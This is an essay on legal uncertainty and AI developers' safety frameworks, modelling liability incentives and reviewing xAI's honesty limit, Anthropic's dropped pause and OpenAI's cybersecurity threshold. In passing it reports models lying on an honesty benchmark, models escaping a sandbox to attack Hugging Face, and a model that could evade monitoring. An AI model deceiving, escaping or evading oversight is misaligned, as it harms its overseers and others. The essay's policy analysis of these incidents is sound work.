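| Where the court's line may fall | Risk chosen if liable developers pay for all harm | Chance of liability at that level | Risk chosen if they pay only for excess harm |
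|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 5.0 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | 4.5 | 0% | 5.4 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.4 | 19% | 5.6 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | 5.0 | 50% | 5.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 5.5 | 55% | 6.2 |

When the range is narrow, a small reduction in risk makes the developer almost certainly safe from lawsuits, so it overcomplies. When the range is very wide, the same reduction hardly changes its chance of liability, so it undercomplies. Neither error reduces the net benefit to society much in this example, from 50 at the best level to about 49.2 at 4.4 and 49.5 at 5.5.

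A rule with a slightly uncertain boundary therefore affects conduct differently from an open-ended standard, as *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* (Johnston, 1991) also argues. A threshold that courts apply with small errors resembles the range from 4 to 6, while "appropriate safeguards" is probably closer to the range from 0 to 10, since juries have hardly begun to say what it requires. On these figures, clarifying the phrase would make the developer more careful. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) similarly finds that people tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. It also finds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time.

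Making the framework more precise doesn't necessarily make the court's line more certain, because a company's policy isn't the standard of care. But breaking a precise commitment may make a finding of negligence more likely. Suppose the line could be anywhere from 0 to 10, the developer has published a limit of 5, and exceeding that limit adds 20 percentage points to its chance of liability. Going slightly over would add 5 in expected damages (0.2 × 25) and almost no profit, so the developer stays at 5 instead of choosing 5.5. This lowers its expected profit from 63.1 to 62.5, so it would need another reason to publish the limit.

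### Damages for excess harm only

The results change if a liable developer pays only for the harm above what the permitted level of risk would have caused. Suppose reasonable safeguards would still have let thieves take 1,000 medical records, but the developer's poor safeguards let them take 10,000. It would then pay for 9,000. A developer that is only just over the line pays almost nothing under this rule, so it gains little by making liability less likely. The second term of the incentive disappears, leaving:

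[1 − *F*(*x*∗)]*L*′(*x*∗)

This can't be negative, so uncertainty never causes overcompliance. In the example, the developer chooses 5.6 instead of 4.4 when the line is between 4 and 6.

According to Calfee and Craswell, when courts know exactly how much harm would have happened anyway, they often limit damages to the harm that carelessness added. When carelessness only makes an accident more likely, courts sometimes make a negligent defendant pay for the whole accident. But a plaintiff normally has to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the accident. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, point out that if courts fully enforce this requirement, a defendant's expected damages cover only the added harm, even though it pays for either all or none of the harm in each case. The more strictly courts require proof of causation, the less reason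 there is to expect vague law to make developers overly cautious.

Adjusting damages can restore the right incentive, but the right adjustment depends on what they cover. When damages cover only excess harm, multiplying them by 1/*F*(*x*∗), which is 2 in the example, brings the developer back to 5. For full damages, the correct multiplier is about 0.57 when the line is between 4 and 6, because the developer is already too careful, and about 1.33 when it is between 0 and 10.

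### What weakens deterrence

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected loss is at most $2 million. Spending $10 million to remove the risk would be well worth it for society but not for the developer. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) mentions this problem as a reason that lawsuits can't control risks to a whole financial system.

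Victims may also fail to discover a breach or connect it with their injury. If the developer in the example is caught only half the time, it raises its risk from 4.4 to 5.2 when the court's line is between 4 and 6. If it is caught only 30% of the time, it chooses 7.7, which is higher than any line the court could draw, because it is better off giving up on compliance and paying damages when caught. In this example it undercomplies whenever the chance of being caught is below about 57%. Multiplying damages by one over the chance of being caught would correct this. Raskolnikov supports the usual multiplier for uncertain detection, but not for uncertainty about what the law requires.

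A developer can escape liability when it is doubtful that its model caused the harm. Suppose criminals would have a 4% chance of carrying out an attack this year without the developer's model and a 6% chance with it. If the attack happens, the chance that the model made the difference is 2 in 6, or about 33%. A plaintiff usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the developer would pay nothing, even though its model increased the risk by half. If the model had raised the chance of an attack to 9%, the probability of causation would be 5 in 9, or about 56%, and the developer might have to pay for all the harm. Calfee and Craswell note that such a cut-off can also cause overcompliance, because a developer slightly above it can escape all liability by becoming slightly safer.

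Some catastrophic risks would be hard to deter even if developers could pay for the harm and victims could prove causation. Risk can't fall below zero, so when the best level is close to zero, a court has much more room to err on the lenient side than on the strict side. Suppose the best level is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and the court's line is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000. A developer at the best level would escape liability 90% of the time. If expected harm is proportional to risk, the term favoring more risk is 0.9 times the harm a disaster would cause, and the term favoring less is only 0.1 times that harm, so the developer has a strong reason to take more risk. Calfee and Craswell likewise conclude that undercompliance is most likely when the best policy is to eliminate almost all risk.

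### When uncertainty may be useful

Calfee and Craswell assume that every company has the same costs and benefits. In *Weighing the Value of Vagueness* (1994), Gillian Hadfield argued that uncertainty looks better when companies differ in ways a court can't see, because a precise requirement encourages companies to behave alike, including those that should behave differently.

In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model, the law requires the amount of care that would be best for a company with average costs. If companies know this amount, most take exactly that much care. In the numerical example, only companies whose costs are more than four times the average take a different amount. A company that could be much safer at little expense has no reason to be, because meeting the requirement already frees it from liability.

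When the requirement is uncertain, extra care keeps reducing the chance of liability, so companies that can provide it cheaply provide more, and companies with high costs provide less. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this smoothing. In their simulation, a little uncertainty raises the total cost of care and accidents because companies take excessive care to be sure of complying. A moderate amount brings the total cost almost down to the ideal. A large amount weakens the incentive to take care so much that the total cost is higher than with no uncertainty.

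They also describe a second effect, projection. A company that doesn't know what care costs others will estimate it partly from its own costs. A developer with excellent monitoring tools, for example, might assume others have them too and expect a court to demand good monitoring from everyone. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" could then lead developers to take different amounts of care without anyone writing a separate threshold for each.

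Smoothing may well apply to AI developers, whose costs surely differ. Projection is less convincing, because there are few leading developers and their lawyers can read competitors' published frameworks. It can also work in the wrong direction. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's example of a law against "abnormally dangerous" activities, people whose own work is dangerous will tend to underestimate how abnormal it is. A company that builds only very capable models could make the same mistake.

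Kotowski and colleagues identify a different advantage of standards: a regulator can learn from what companies do before it settles the details. In their model, only the company knows its own cost of complying, so a regulator writing a rule has to guess these costs at the start. Under a standard, the regulator first watches how much care companies take, infers their costs, and then decides what to require. But companies have to guess what that requirement will be. Those that guess too low have to make expensive changes later, and those that guess too high waste money.

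Waiting to see what companies do before setting a rule works best when there are many small companies, because no single one can affect the regulator's conclusion much. A large company has a reason to do less than it could so that the regulator will ask for less. Suppose a safeguard would be worth $10 million to the public and would cost $6 million to build into a new model, but $11 million to add after release. A developer that leaves it out can later argue, correctly, that adding it isn't worth the cost. A regulator that expects this should set a rule before the release.

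Frontier AI has a few large developers, so there is a considerable risk that they will act strategically. The risk is smaller in a negligence case than under a regulator, because a jury awards damages for past harm and doesn't have to ask whether adding the safeguard now would be worthwhile. But developers may still influence juries through industry practice. If all the leading companies leave out a safeguard, each can cite the others as evidence that leaving it out was reasonable. Courts don't have to accept this argument, and in *The T.J. Hooper* the court rejected a similar one from tugboat owners.

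Companies may prefer clarity or uncertainty, depending on how officials enforce the law. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, the legal scholars Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov summarise a model of when uncertainty hurts a company that doesn't mind risk for its own sake. In the model, uncertainty hurts the company when officials concentrate on the worst violations, or when penalties rise with the seriousness of the violation. The company gains nothing if its conduct turns out to be far better than the law required, but it is more likely to face a penalty if its conduct is far worse. They cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters said they would pay higher taxes for more clarity about acceptable tax planning.

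In this model, uncertainty about things unrelated to the company's care, such as the size of the regulator's budget, does not harm the company. If the chance of detection is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, a risk-neutral company plans as if it were 20%. Uncertainty about the law can benefit a company that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. Such a regulator approves only conduct that seems clearly lawful, and a borderline proposal is more likely to seem so when interpretations vary widely. These results concern the company's interests, not the public's. A developer that had to get each model approved before release might therefore favour vague criteria for reasons unrelated to safety.

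### Biased developers and biased juries

These models assume that companies judge their chances without bias. Korobkin describes experiments in which people read the same facts about a lawsuit and played either the plaintiff or the defendant. Each side thought the facts favoured it. He expects this self-serving bias to matter more under standards than under rules, which leave less room for wishful interpretation.

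The worked example shows how such a bias can change the outcome. Suppose the court's line will actually fall between 4 and 6, but the developer expects it to fall between 5 and 7. The developer chooses 5, believing it can't be liable, although the true chance is 50%. Its optimism happens to offset its tendency to overcomply, so it chooses the best level for society. If it is more optimistic and expects a line between 6 and 8, it chooses 6 and is certain to be over the real line. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, leading the developer to take more care.

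Juries are prone to hindsight bias, since people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Korobkin expects this bias to make standards, but not rules, stricter in practice.

A stricter jury doesn't always make a developer more careful. If hindsight shifts the range where the court might draw the line from 4–6 to 3–5, the developer reduces its risk from 4.4 to 4. But if the range shifts to 1–3, complying costs too much, and the developer accepts that it will be liable for any accident. Since it then bears the cost of all the harm, it chooses 5, the best level. If it lacks the assets to pay, it will take more risk than 5.

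Korobkin doesn't claim to know which of these effects is stronger. He concedes that behavioural analysis often identifies opposing effects, and that ordinary economic analysis of rules and standards has the same weakness.

### Experiments on vague instructions

Experiments on rules and standards suggest that vague wording alone doesn't make people careless. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms. Their effects differed when participants had this information, and norms of disobedience had a much greater influence than norms of compliance. A second study found a similar relationship between vague law and self-interest. If AI developers respond the same way, the effect of a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" will depend partly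 on how competitors behave and how much money is at stake.

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, used a simple computer game to measure how ambiguity affects rule breaking. American participants moved a circle past a red traffic light to a finish line. They began with £1 and lost 5 pence a second until they finished. The stated rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds, but there was no punishment for breaking it. When the light went straight from red to green, 58% waited for green, compared with only 39% in a version where it turned yellow after nine seconds.

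Some participants also saw how an earlier player had behaved. With the plain red and green light, compliance fell to 47% when that player had gone through the red light immediately and to 39% when the player had left after nine seconds. Seeing a player wait for green raised compliance slightly, to 64%. Combining the yellow light with a player who left after nine seconds reduced compliance no more than either did alone, which suggests that one excuse was enough for most people who wanted one. In the condition with the lowest compliance, 31% still waited for green. A separate group that judged this behavior disapproved less of bending the rule when there was a yellow light.

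The two studies had 3,226 participants, with about 200 in each condition, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the main result. But the rule wasn't really vague, because participants had to wait for green and yellow isn't green. The experiment therefore shows that people will use a weak excuse to break a fairly clear rule, and vaguer wording might give them a better excuse. The participants also risked no penalty and decided alone, with only a few pence at stake, while a developer may face lawsuits and has committees to review its decisions. The result is more relevant to promises that outsiders can't check than to those likely to end up in court.

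Feldman and Harel found that examples of disobedience were more influential than examples of obedience, as did Molleman and colleagues. A developer that releases a model without adequate safeguards may therefore weaken its competitors' commitments more than a careful developer strengthens them.

People can also fall short because they don't know what to do. *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018) reports that when participants needed information and guidance, as in an editing task, specific instructions led to better performance than a vague standard. Engineers who want to comply may also do better with a list of required tests than with an instruction to test "appropriately", if the list is good.

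A developer could also keep the open wording and teach its staff how to apply it. Puntiroli (2025), in *Seeing through the fog*, found that dishonesty increased with the ambiguity of a task, but that brief training in how to interpret the information reduced it. A safety committee might similarly study past decisions on which safeguards were sufficient and why. Such training removes honest confusion and makes excuses harder to believe, but it doesn't reduce the profit from an early release.

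Legal duties may also influence people more than the expected penalties would suggest. *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but might cause losses to strangers. Some faced no liability, some were liable for any harm, and some were liable only if the harm outweighed the benefit, which resembles negligence. Enforcement was either perfect or too weak to deter anyone by itself. Liability strengthened concern for others, and liability for all harm seemed to have a greater effect than the negligence rule. This gives some reason to hope that developers' staff will take a legal duty seriously even when a lawsuit is unlikely, though the participants didn't face pressure from investors or competitors.

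## Checking how numerical and stop-work thresholds held up in practice

A precise threshold should be easier for outsiders to check than "appropriate safeguards", and harder for a developer to interpret in its own favour. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have each attached a definite consequence to a threshold. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's numerical limit and later dropped that limit. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI didn't answer directly when critics argued that its models had reached the level at which it had promised to halt development, though it took expensive precautions with a later model.

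### xAI's limit on dishonest models

In a framework dated August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a condition for deploying a system. MASK is a public test of 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, ask separately what it believes, and compare the answers. xAI calculates the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

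Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. With 1,000 questions, chance would usually move a score by no more than about three percentage points, so the model was well over the limit. xAI released it anyway, and the card doesn't mention the limit. xAI said it had designed the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

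xAI argued that the score didn't matter much, which is a reason to make an exception to the limit rather than an interpretation of it. Gallagher summarises this as an argument that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, which isn't quite what xAI claimed.

An argument about scope would have been weak in any case. The framework applied the limit to "system deployment" without exempting coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the card that it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act through tools. In xAI's favour, it ran MASK without the software that normally connects the model to a user's files and tools, so the score reflects a use that xAI thought would be uncommon. But xAI had chosen that test itself less than a week earlier.

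The framework contained a better defence, which the card doesn't use. xAI had written that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. Its example was giving a model with hacking abilities to trusted defenders. This clause makes the limit resemble a presumptive rule, which applies unless there is sufficient reason to depart from it. However, xAI didn't require itself to announce an exception or give reasons, so readers couldn't tell an exception from a breach.

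Other models scored close to the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reported dishonesty rates of 49% when the model reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. (Gallagher's article calls the 49% an honesty rate, apparently by mistake.) According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its model catalogue, Grok 4 Fast scored 47% with reasoning and 63% without. It was therefore below the limit with reasoning and above it without, and xAI hadn't specified which setting counted.

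A score of 49% was within the limit as written, but it is weak evidence that the model lies less than half the time in such situations. If the true rate were exactly 50%, a test of this size would produce a score of 49% or less about 27% of the time. A developer that tested several versions and released the first to pass could comply partly by luck. There is no evidence that xAI did this.

Grok 4 had scored 43%, so by this measure Grok 4.1 was less honest than its predecessor, but the limit did not distinguish between them. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this, because a developer that knows exactly where the limit is gains nothing by doing better than it requires.

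### What the MASK number measured

xAI used the limit to address the risk of losing control of a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That is a little too strong, since a model that lies readily would be harder to supervise. But a model could pass MASK and still sabotage its developer's work without being asked about it. The post introducing the test, *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, calls it "only a first step".

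The limit was probably overinclusive as well. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses corrected grading, which no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% under this grading. Some of the 71.9% may therefore have been harmless role-play. But xAI didn't publish old and new grades for the same model, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the new grading from any improvement in honesty.

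For a coding model, falsely claiming to have fixed a bug is a more worrying lie. The Grok 4.5 card includes an internal test for this, which checks a model's claims about its work against the state of the files. The 2025 limit would not have applied to the result.

The formula also allows a model to pass without becoming more honest. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 900 of the 1,000 questions and lies on 520 of those, for a score of 52%. If the number of questions with consistent beliefs falls to 800 and the model lies at the same rate on them, it lies on about 462 and passes with a score of 46%.

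xAI's framework had a second numerical limit, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. On the Grok 4.1 card, the filter that screens such questions missed 3% of those about biology. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20%. The model might still have refused the questions that got through, so these aren't answer rates. But xAI hadn't said whether the limit applied to ordinary questions or to attacks, and the choice could decide whether a model passed.

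xAI (2025) kept both limits in a revised framework that December. By April 2026, however, it had changed the honesty test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27% on a "modified version" of MASK for a single model working alone. xAI gave no score for a mode in which several copies work together, because the test required instructions that interfered with theirs. The limit covered "system deployment", so one of the two ways of deploying the model had no result to compare with it.

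On June 30, 2026, xAI replaced the framework with one without the MASK limit (xAI, 2026). xAI now proceeds only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", a decision that reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence. The Grok 4.5 card, published two weeks later, describes the honesty score as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

xAI probably didn't drop the number to rescue a failing model, since its most recent published score was well under the limit. The new framework borrows much of its vocabulary from a European code of practice, and xAI may have concluded that the test was a poor one. But it could have lowered the limit to 1 in 4, or replaced it with a test of false claims about completed work. Instead, it turned a rule into a standard that it applies itself.

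### Anthropic's move away from if-then commitments

Under Anthropic's original policy, if a model reached a specified capability, the company would put the corresponding safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause and the lists of required safeguards.

Anthropic now has a fixed deadline for publishing some risk analyses, so not every commitment became more open-ended. But its firmest commitments are now about what it discloses, whereas they used to include what it would do about a danger.

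Version 3.4, the latest, commits Anthropic to delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, made part of the case for the change. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. As an insider, he had reasons to say so, but he had little to gain from admitting the pressure existed.

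The pressure came from combining a firm response with a trigger that required judgement. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $600 million, and its staff are 60% sure that a model has crossed the threshold. Every subjective assessment, like those Anthropic relied on for Claude Opus 4.6, could then affect whether the company loses that money. Staff can be candid more easily if crossing the threshold only means publishing an analysis that costs $1 million.

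Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to attach an enormous penalty to an uncertain finding that the company makes about itself, but a weaker reason to remove the penalty. A developer may report a finding more honestly when it has few consequences, but the report no longer leads to a pause. Anthropic could also have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

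Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a different reason. He told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is an argument against any promise that would make the company fall behind, whether precise or vague. A promise to pause "when appropriate" would set the company back just as much if it took the promise seriously, although it would be easier to avoid.

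A company can also allow for competitors without abandoning a commitment. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Those conditions leave much to OpenAI's judgement, but critics would know from the announcement that it had used the exception.

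In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher largely accepts Kaplan's account of the pressure but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the commitments failed because they applied to Anthropic alone and that the solution is to bind its competitors too. Gallagher also doubts that Anthropic wanted to be bound, since it wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with California's law.

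The competition argument is hard to dismiss for a single company. But Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the original policy, so it could have anticipated the argument. If it always intended to pause only when others did, it should have said so then, and readers who relied on the promise would have given it less weight.

### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

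The response is about as firm as one can be, but words like "many", "hardened" and "novel" leave the trigger open to interpretation. OpenAI also said its decisions about thresholds would reflect "holistic judgment" as well as test results.

GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model seemed to meet the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported this, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

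OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold, and said it was conducting a review. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it didn't specifically mention the unreleased model.

Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack might not have covered "all severity levels", which could require flaws such as one that gives control of the core of an operating system. Two victims are also hardly "many" systems. But these doubts affect only the first route to Critical. The second has no condition on severity or the number of systems, and an unplanned attack that began inside a locked-down environment fits it better. OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was novel or the targets were hardened. The critics' interpretation is plausible, but public reports of the attack don't settle it.

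If the models were Critical, OpenAI missed or ignored its own threshold for halting development. If they were only High, the threshold was underinclusive, because models below it could already escape and attack another company. OpenAI partly conceded that the threshold was underinclusive when it said in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework.

The framework worked better for Astra, a later model that wasn't involved in the attack. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The threshold therefore led to expensive precautions before the evidence was conclusive.

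OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training is less clear evidence for the threshold, because OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face attack. The company then continued smaller-scale work and restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it designated Astra as Critical.

Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on when Astra became Critical. If a model becomes Critical as soon as it has the required ability, Astra may well have been Critical during August, while some of its development continued. If it becomes Critical only when OpenAI decides that it is, the promise took effect on September 1, when the company already had safeguards it considered sufficient. The first interpretation fits the text better, because the threshold describes what a model can do. But OpenAI could end the halt by specifying safeguards, and outsiders can't tell exactly when it did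 so. Even a firmly worded promise to halt does little to constrain a developer if that developer controls when the halt begins and ends.

OpenAI's explanation of its decision helps clarify the threshold. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full administrative control of a hardened operating system. That is close to the kind of control Johnston had suggested might be necessary. If OpenAI had published equally detailed findings about the July models, outsiders could have compared the two sets of findings.

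OpenAI released the model two days after the designation. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but models of its class could evade some of the company's monitoring under adversarial conditions. OpenAI noted that this evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. The decision to release may have been reasonable, but it depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That is a standard, even though the process began with a promise to stop.

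### Which failures belong to rules

A failure may come from using a rule or from letting a developer enforce its own rule. To tell which, one can ask whether the failure would still have happened if an independent body had applied the same wording, or if the developer had applied a vague commitment instead.

| Failure | Would an independent enforcer prevent it? | Would a vague commitment avoid it? |
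|---|---|---|
| xAI releases a model above its limit | Probably | No |
| MASK misses important kinds of deception | No | Partly, by allowing other evidence |
| A model at 49% passes as easily as one at 43% | No | Partly, if more honesty counts in the developer's favour |
| Staff feel pressure to deny that a model crossed a threshold | Mostly, if the enforcer runs the tests | Only if crossing it also has milder consequences |
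| OpenAI doesn't say whether its July models were Critical | Yes, if it must publish its decisions | No |
| A developer repeals an inconvenient limit | Only if the developer needs its consent | Partly, because reinterpretation may be enough |

The second and third failures result from using rules. An honest outside enforcer would have had to pass a deceptive model that did well on MASK, and would have had no reason to treat 49% differently from 43%. Better tests and frequent revision can reduce these problems, but any fixed limit will have them to some extent.

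The first failure would have been worse under a vague commitment. If xAI had promised only that its models would be "acceptably honest", its statement that a score of 71.9% raised no serious concerns would have been an interpretation of that promise, and critics could only have disagreed with it. Because xAI had published a number, anyone who read both documents could see the conflict.

Developers can easily repeal rules they wrote themselves, and they have more reason to repeal a precise rule because they have less room to reinterpret it. But removing a number or a promise to pause leaves a visible difference between two versions of a document, while a committee that gradually accepts weaker safeguards as "appropriate" may leave no public trace.

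This difference in visibility also makes it risky to compare precise commitments (rules) with vague ones (standards) by counting known failures. Suppose developers break 10 rules and 20 standards, and outsiders discover 80% of the broken rules but only 10% of the broken standards. The public record will then show 8 broken rules and 2 broken standards, although developers broke twice as many standards as rules.

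## Judging what each form gives plaintiffs and defendants in a negligence case

Suppose the family of the patient who died in the hospital attack learns that the developer had promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. To prove that the developer broke this promise, the family has to show that compute rose fourfold and that no test followed. Training logs and test records would normally show whether both are true. If the developer had instead promised "appropriate safeguards", the family would first have to persuade the court of what "appropriate" required.

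*Anticipating litigation in contract design*, by Scott and George Triantis, explains how this extra step works in contract disputes. When a term is vague, the court relies on each side to propose "proxies", more specific facts that would show whether the promise was kept, and to offer evidence about them. If a seller promised a widget weighing ten pounds, the court only has to decide whose weighing to believe. If the seller promised one of "merchantable" quality, weight is just one possible proxy, and the court has to decide which proxies count and how much.

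In the hospital case, the developer might propose measuring its safeguards by the hours testers spent attacking the model, while the family might propose the time the developer took to notice a real attack. The same safeguards could look good by one measure and bad by the other. Both sides would probably need experts to defend their proxies, and federal judges can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, which is a serious risk for a plaintiff in a field with few settled practices. The family's safest proxies may come from the developer, such as the safeguards it used on an earlier model or a warning from its own auditor.

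Scott and Triantis see advantages in leaving this work until later. The parties pay for it only if a dispute arises and they don't settle, and by then the court may have better information. But both parties to a contract accepted the vague term and could weigh its later cost against the saving in drafting. The patient's family never agreed to the developer's vague clause, yet they now bear much of the cost of proving what it meant, while the developer saved the cost of drafting a precise one.

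A precise clause doesn't always remove the need for experts, because a developer's framework doesn't set the standard of care. In *FFE Transportation Services v. Fulgham* (2004), a driver who was hurt when a trailer came loose from his truck relied partly on the company's own inspection policy. The Supreme Court of Texas held that the policy alone didn't establish what a reasonably careful company would do, and that he needed expert testimony on how to inspect such trailers.

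The family must also prove that the breach caused the death. When Anthropic completed an evaluation three days late, anyone with the dates could show that it had missed its deadline, but it is hard to see what harm the delay could have done.

### A $50 million claim

An invented example shows how much these differences could be worth. The family claims $50 million, so its claim is worth that amount multiplied by its chance of winning, minus its legal costs.

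| Situation | Chance of winning | Legal costs | Value of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer broke a precise clause | 80% | $2 million | $38 million |
| The clause was open | 40% | $6 million | $14 million |
| The developer kept a precise clause but was careless anyway | 10% | $2 million | $3 million |

Precision therefore helps the plaintiff when the developer broke the clause and helps the developer when it kept the clause. Which effect matters more depends on how often careless conduct also breaks the clause. If *q* is the share of careless conduct that does, a precise clause is better for plaintiffs on average when:

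38*q* + 3(1 − *q*) > 14

This is true if *q* is above about 31%, which it easily will be for a clause that covers the likely causes of harm. It won't be for a badly underinclusive clause, and the developer could write one that leaves out its own weaknesses, which it knows better than anyone.

The result is sensitive to the 10% figure, which assumes that jurors give a developer a lot of credit for keeping its commitments. But a jury can still find a developer negligent when it has followed its own rule. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the court in *The T.J. Hooper* justified its decision by comparing the cost of a working radio with the value of the lost cargo. A jury could make the same comparison for a developer that ran every test it had promised. If another $1 million of monitoring would have reduced the chance of a $50 million loss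 by ten percentage points, it would have prevented $5 million of expected harm, so leaving it out looks careless. If the chance of winning against a developer that complied with its clause is 25% instead of 10%, that claim is worth $10.5 million, and a precise clause favours plaintiffs once *q* exceeds about 13%.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and they cite supporting research from the nuclear industry involving judges, lawyers and insurers. This is plausible when the records show careful reasoning, including under an open clause, where they are the developer's best evidence of what it considered appropriate. Equally thorough records would hurt a developer that overruled its own engineers.

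### Early rulings, settlements and abandoned claims

A judge can grant summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial, if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. A precise clause can remove one dispute, because the judge can check the logs for the promised test. But the plaintiff seldom wins the whole case this way, since juries normally decide what reasonable care required.

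An open clause makes summary judgment harder for both sides if each has a credible expert, because a disagreement between experts usually calls for a trial. The developer is most likely to win early if the plaintiff has no admissible expert evidence about what was "appropriate". The claim can then fail however poor the safeguards were.

Most civil suits settle. Suppose both sides have the same legal costs and agree on the odds. If the developer broke a precise clause, the family will accept anything above $38 million and the developer will pay up to $42 million, which is the expected award plus its costs. Under the open clause the range is wider, from $14 million to $26 million, because settling also saves both sides the expense of arguing about proxies.

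However, the two sides are less likely to agree on the odds when the clause is open. If the family thinks it has a 55% chance of winning and the developer puts it at 25%, the family will want at least $21.5 million and the developer will offer at most $18.5 million, so they go to trial. The estimates have to differ by more than 24 percentage points to prevent a settlement under the open clause, while a gap of eight points is enough when the developer broke a precise one. But it is harder for either side to overestimate its chances when the dispute is about a missing test than when it is about the word "appropriate". The example doesn't show which form would lead to more trials, because that depends on how far the vague wording drives the two estimates apart.

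The form of a commitment also affects which claims reach a lawyer. With the same costs and odds, suing over a broken precise clause is worthwhile for any claim above $2.5 million. The claim has to exceed $15 million under the open clause, and $20 million if the developer complied with a precise clause. An open commitment therefore protects the developer from moderate claims, even good ones. For example, the theft of a set of medical records might never lead to a lawsuit, while a hospital death could.

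Many injured people also depend on a lawyer who pays the costs in return for a share of the award. A lawyer who takes one third could expect to make about $11.3 million from the $50 million claim if the developer broke a precise clause, but to lose $0.3 million if the developer complied with it. Under the open clause, the lawyer could expect to make $0.7 million.

A family often can't tell which of these cases it has until it sues and obtains the developer's records. If the clause is precise, the family may quickly find a broken promise in the records, or decide to drop a weak claim. If the clause is open, the family could read every record and still not know whether the safeguards were "appropriate".

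### Specific and general policies in court

Courts have not yet decided how much weight an AI safety framework deserves, but they have faced similar questions about other organisations' policies. In *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), an officer directed a driver to stop in the center median of a highway, where a truck hit the car and injured the people inside. The Highway Patrol's safety manual generally called for stops on the right shoulder. The trial judge granted summary judgment for the officer and the state, but the Supreme Court of California let the case continue. It accepted that the manual didn't set the standard of care, but relied on it as evidence that a jury could find the officer's choice unreasonable.

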